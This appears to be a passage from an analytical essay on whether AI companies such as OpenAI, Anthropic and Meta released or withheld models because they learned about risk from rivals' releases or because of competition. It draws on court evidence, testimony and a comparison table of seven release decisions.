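The best evidence about motives is an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. It became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Altman wanted OpenAI to publish a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before Stability AI, a company that published open models, or someone else did. He wrote that this would help "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts to raise money (quoted in Willison, 2026).

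Altman wanted to make a capability public first so that rivals would have less reason to, which is different from arguing that it was already public. He may have had a safety motive, since fewer open developers would mean fewer models outside anyone's control, but the remark about funding fits a commercial motive better. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time.

OpenAI's leaders also discussed Stability in text messages that year, which *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes from unsealed court evidence. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and was "not going far enough to really hurt stability." Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, saw an opportunity to reach developers, keep OpenAI's lead and reduce competition. But she wrote that it was "not in line at all with my motivations" to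 get a model out within weeks "at any cost" because Stability was about to publish a similar one.

Murati welcomed one competitive reason for releasing and rejected another in the same exchange, so it is hard to assign OpenAI a single motive from these messages. They do show that its leaders discussed rivals' releases as a commercial problem more than two years before R1. In the passages that Willison and Heath quoted, nobody treated Stability's plans as evidence about whether such models were safe.

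OpenAI was also under pressure from an investor. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quoted, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. Musk's lawyers had reason to present the company as greedy, but Altman himself argued in testimony in May 2026 that switching to a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

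Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, agreed in testimony that the board fired Altman in 2023 partly because he had failed to disclose that a test release of GPT-4 in India went ahead without review by the joint safety board OpenAI ran with Microsoft. If so, OpenAI had sometimes put speed ahead of its own procedures well before R1, and without citing any rival. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but it was ruling on Musk's claims and did not decide why OpenAI had released particular models.

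Closer to R1's release, a person who had worked on testing o3 told the Financial Times that demand was behind the shorter tests of April 2025. "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster," the person said, in remarks that Windows Central quoted. Testers may not know why executives choose a date, but this person did not suggest that OpenAI had found the technology safer than expected, and recalled more thorough testing when the technology mattered less.

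One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, made a more sweeping claim, expecting competition to push firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable." This is a prediction about companies in general by someone who may never have worked at one. But another comment in the study was that developers have a selfish reason to be careful, because an AI version of the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island would bring a public and regulatory backlash.

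### Four tests of what developers did

Developers' conduct can supplement this limited testimony. A developer needed enough time after a rival's release to learn from it. If it did learn, it should be able to cite evidence about danger, such as test results, and not only the existence of the rival's model. It should slow down after bad news about rivals' models as readily as it speeds up after good news. If it cares about danger at all, it should also sometimes hold back while others ship, accepting the disadvantage. The table applies these tests, in that order, to seven decisions.

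| Decision | Timing | Content | Symmetry | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2 (November 2019) | Nine months of study | Its own survey and search for misuse | No clear case to judge by | Waited over two months after students published an equal model |
| OpenAI launches o3-mini, free to all (January 2025) | Eleven days after R1 | Competition, not danger | Too early to tell | None |
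| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals (April 2025) | Twelve weeks after R1 | A rival's weak safeguards, treated as a new danger | The clause allows only looser requirements | OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss (August 2025) | Over six months after R1 | Tests of its own and rivals' models | A large lead over rivals could have counted against release | Some weeks' delay |
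| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | Over two years after the first policy | Unclear tests, politics and rivals' expected conduct | Loosened its rules as danger became harder to rule out | Kept Mythos from the public soon afterwards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Not a response to a rival | Its own tests | Bad news about its own model slowed it | Gave up an October launch |
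| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Eleven weeks after K3's weights | Its own thresholds, with few details | No sign | None clear, since keeping its best model closed also suits its business |

Timing is the easiest test, but it mostly helps to rule out learning. OpenAI had finished o3-mini before R1 came out, so it can't have learned from R1 that o3-mini was safe to build. Even when a developer had time to learn from an earlier release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the order of events doesn't show that it did, because both companies may have been reacting to something else. For example, Moonshot announced k1.5 on the day R1 came out, four months after OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning models worked.

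*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) ran into the same difficulty when it examined how companies began to disclose AI risks. If companies had learned from the first one to disclose a risk, disclosures of that risk should have spread gradually. Instead, disclosures of many kinds of risk rose together after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of companies disclosing any AI harm went from 13% at the end of that year to 46% two years later. Incidents at other companies had preceded 98% of the first disclosures, so their timing could not separate the influence of those incidents from that of ChatGPT. AI models are now released so often that almost every release follows a rival's by a few weeks, so it could likewise be a mistake to treat each as a response to the last.

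The companies' arguments are more informative. Most of the decisions rested on a developer's own results or on competition. OpenAI and Meta compared gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer with rivals' models to estimate marginal risk. Neither company argued that a capability must be harmless because a rival had already published it.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI considers competition only as a reason to tolerate more dangerous capabilities, never fewer. That is a fair description of the clause on rivals, which has no counterpart requiring OpenAI to tighten its rules when a rival's model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. OpenAI's staff could still choose to become more cautious after studying a rival's model.

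Developers have copied each other's caution as well as each other's releases. Several did so after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and Anthropic says others did after it published its first safety policy in 2023. But most of these cases came when less money was at stake, and publishing a policy costs a company much less than withholding a finished product.

The cost test shows that some developers let evidence of danger affect their releases. OpenAI passed it with GPT-2 and again with GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic passed it with Mythos. In each case the company relied mainly on what it knew about its own model. The test is weaker evidence of whether these companies are candid when they cite rivals, since a company can be careful with its most dangerous model and still make convenient arguments about its other models.

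### The best evidence for learning

gpt-oss comes closest to a case of a developer learning from its rivals. If the three Chinese models OpenAI tested had all done far worse than gpt-oss in biology, the company would have had to explain why it was publishing a significant advance. It designed a comparison that could have come out against it, and a company that wanted only an excuse could have chosen an easier one.

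Companies may also have learned more than they announced. An executive who privately concludes that open models have caused less harm than expected gains little by publishing the reasoning, and the company's lawyers may advise against it. Companies also had more evidence by late 2025. People had been using LLaMA and its successors for more than two years, and developers could test those models themselves instead of guessing at their rivals' results.

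But the lessons the companies demonstrably drew from R1 were about training methods and competition. Altman concluded that OpenAI would have less of a lead, and Baidu's chief executive that opening models would help people adopt them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had warned that this kind of lesson could make developers less careful. Results on dangerous capabilities often reflect a model's overall ability, so a developer that sees a rival's results may realize it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. It would have learned something true from its rival, but nothing more about the danger.

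### The best evidence for excuses

One reason to suspect competitive rationalization is that the argument about rivals often led to a looser rule or another release. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new policy both moved toward looser rules, and Meta gave little explanation for opening a version of Muse Spark. The 2022 emails and texts show executives thinking about rivals' releases in terms of lead, funding and harm to a competitor. If competitive pressure is as strong as the race models suggest, we would expect companies to use whatever respectable reason was available.

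The argument that developers were excusing their own releases is weaker for early 2025, the period people most associate with R1. To rationalize a release, a company has to offer a reason about risk, and OpenAI offered none for o3-mini. Its executives said they wanted to win, which may have been unwise.

The charge fits Muse Glimmer better, because Meta did argue from risk and also had commercial reasons to publish. Meta's main comparison, with models of the same size such as Gemma 4, was largely sound, but that doesn't establish that it was why Meta published. Showing that it wasn't would require internal documents, such as a record that Meta had decided to publish before it ran the tests. No such documents are public, and the ones from the Musk case concern a different company and come mostly from earlier years.

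### An argument that needs no learning

A developer can also sincerely make the counterfactual claim without changing its view of how dangerous a capability is. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the choice to publish or withhold weights this way. The actors in its model never learn from one another, and the value of withholding depends on whom it delays. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that a company's safety measures achieve less when other companies lack comparable ones, and that weaker rules at one company pressure the others to match them.

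The history fits this explanation fairly well. Developers had argued since GPT-2 that a capability was already public, and the NTIA had adopted marginal risk as its framework in 2024, so nobody invented the idea to justify a response to R1.

A developer that sincerely held this view would keep calling the capability dangerous, support rules that bound every developer, and hold back when no rival had a comparable model. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge serious risks even when its models add little to them, and it wants regulation. Under its clause, OpenAI treats a rival's careless release as a new danger, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when nobody had published an equal model. Meta's record is more ambiguous, because the company keeps Muse Wonder closed for performance reasons as well as security.

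Even a sincere claim that a capability is already public can be wrong. A company chooses which models to compare with its own, how much weight to give their safeguards, and whether to count models that rivals have not yet released. Each judgment can be slightly biased toward the decision the company prefers, even if everyone involved is honest. If most developers share this bias, they may all overestimate how much is already public and be reassured by each other's agreement.

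Records made before a decision would help separate sincere judgments from convenient ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls for such records, including which substitutes were available and what it cost to remove a model's safeguards. METR had suggested that developers disclose their thresholds before each round of tests, and developers could also list the public models they would count as equivalent. If a developer then released a model despite a result that it had said would prevent release, outsiders would know that the decision was based on something other than those tests.
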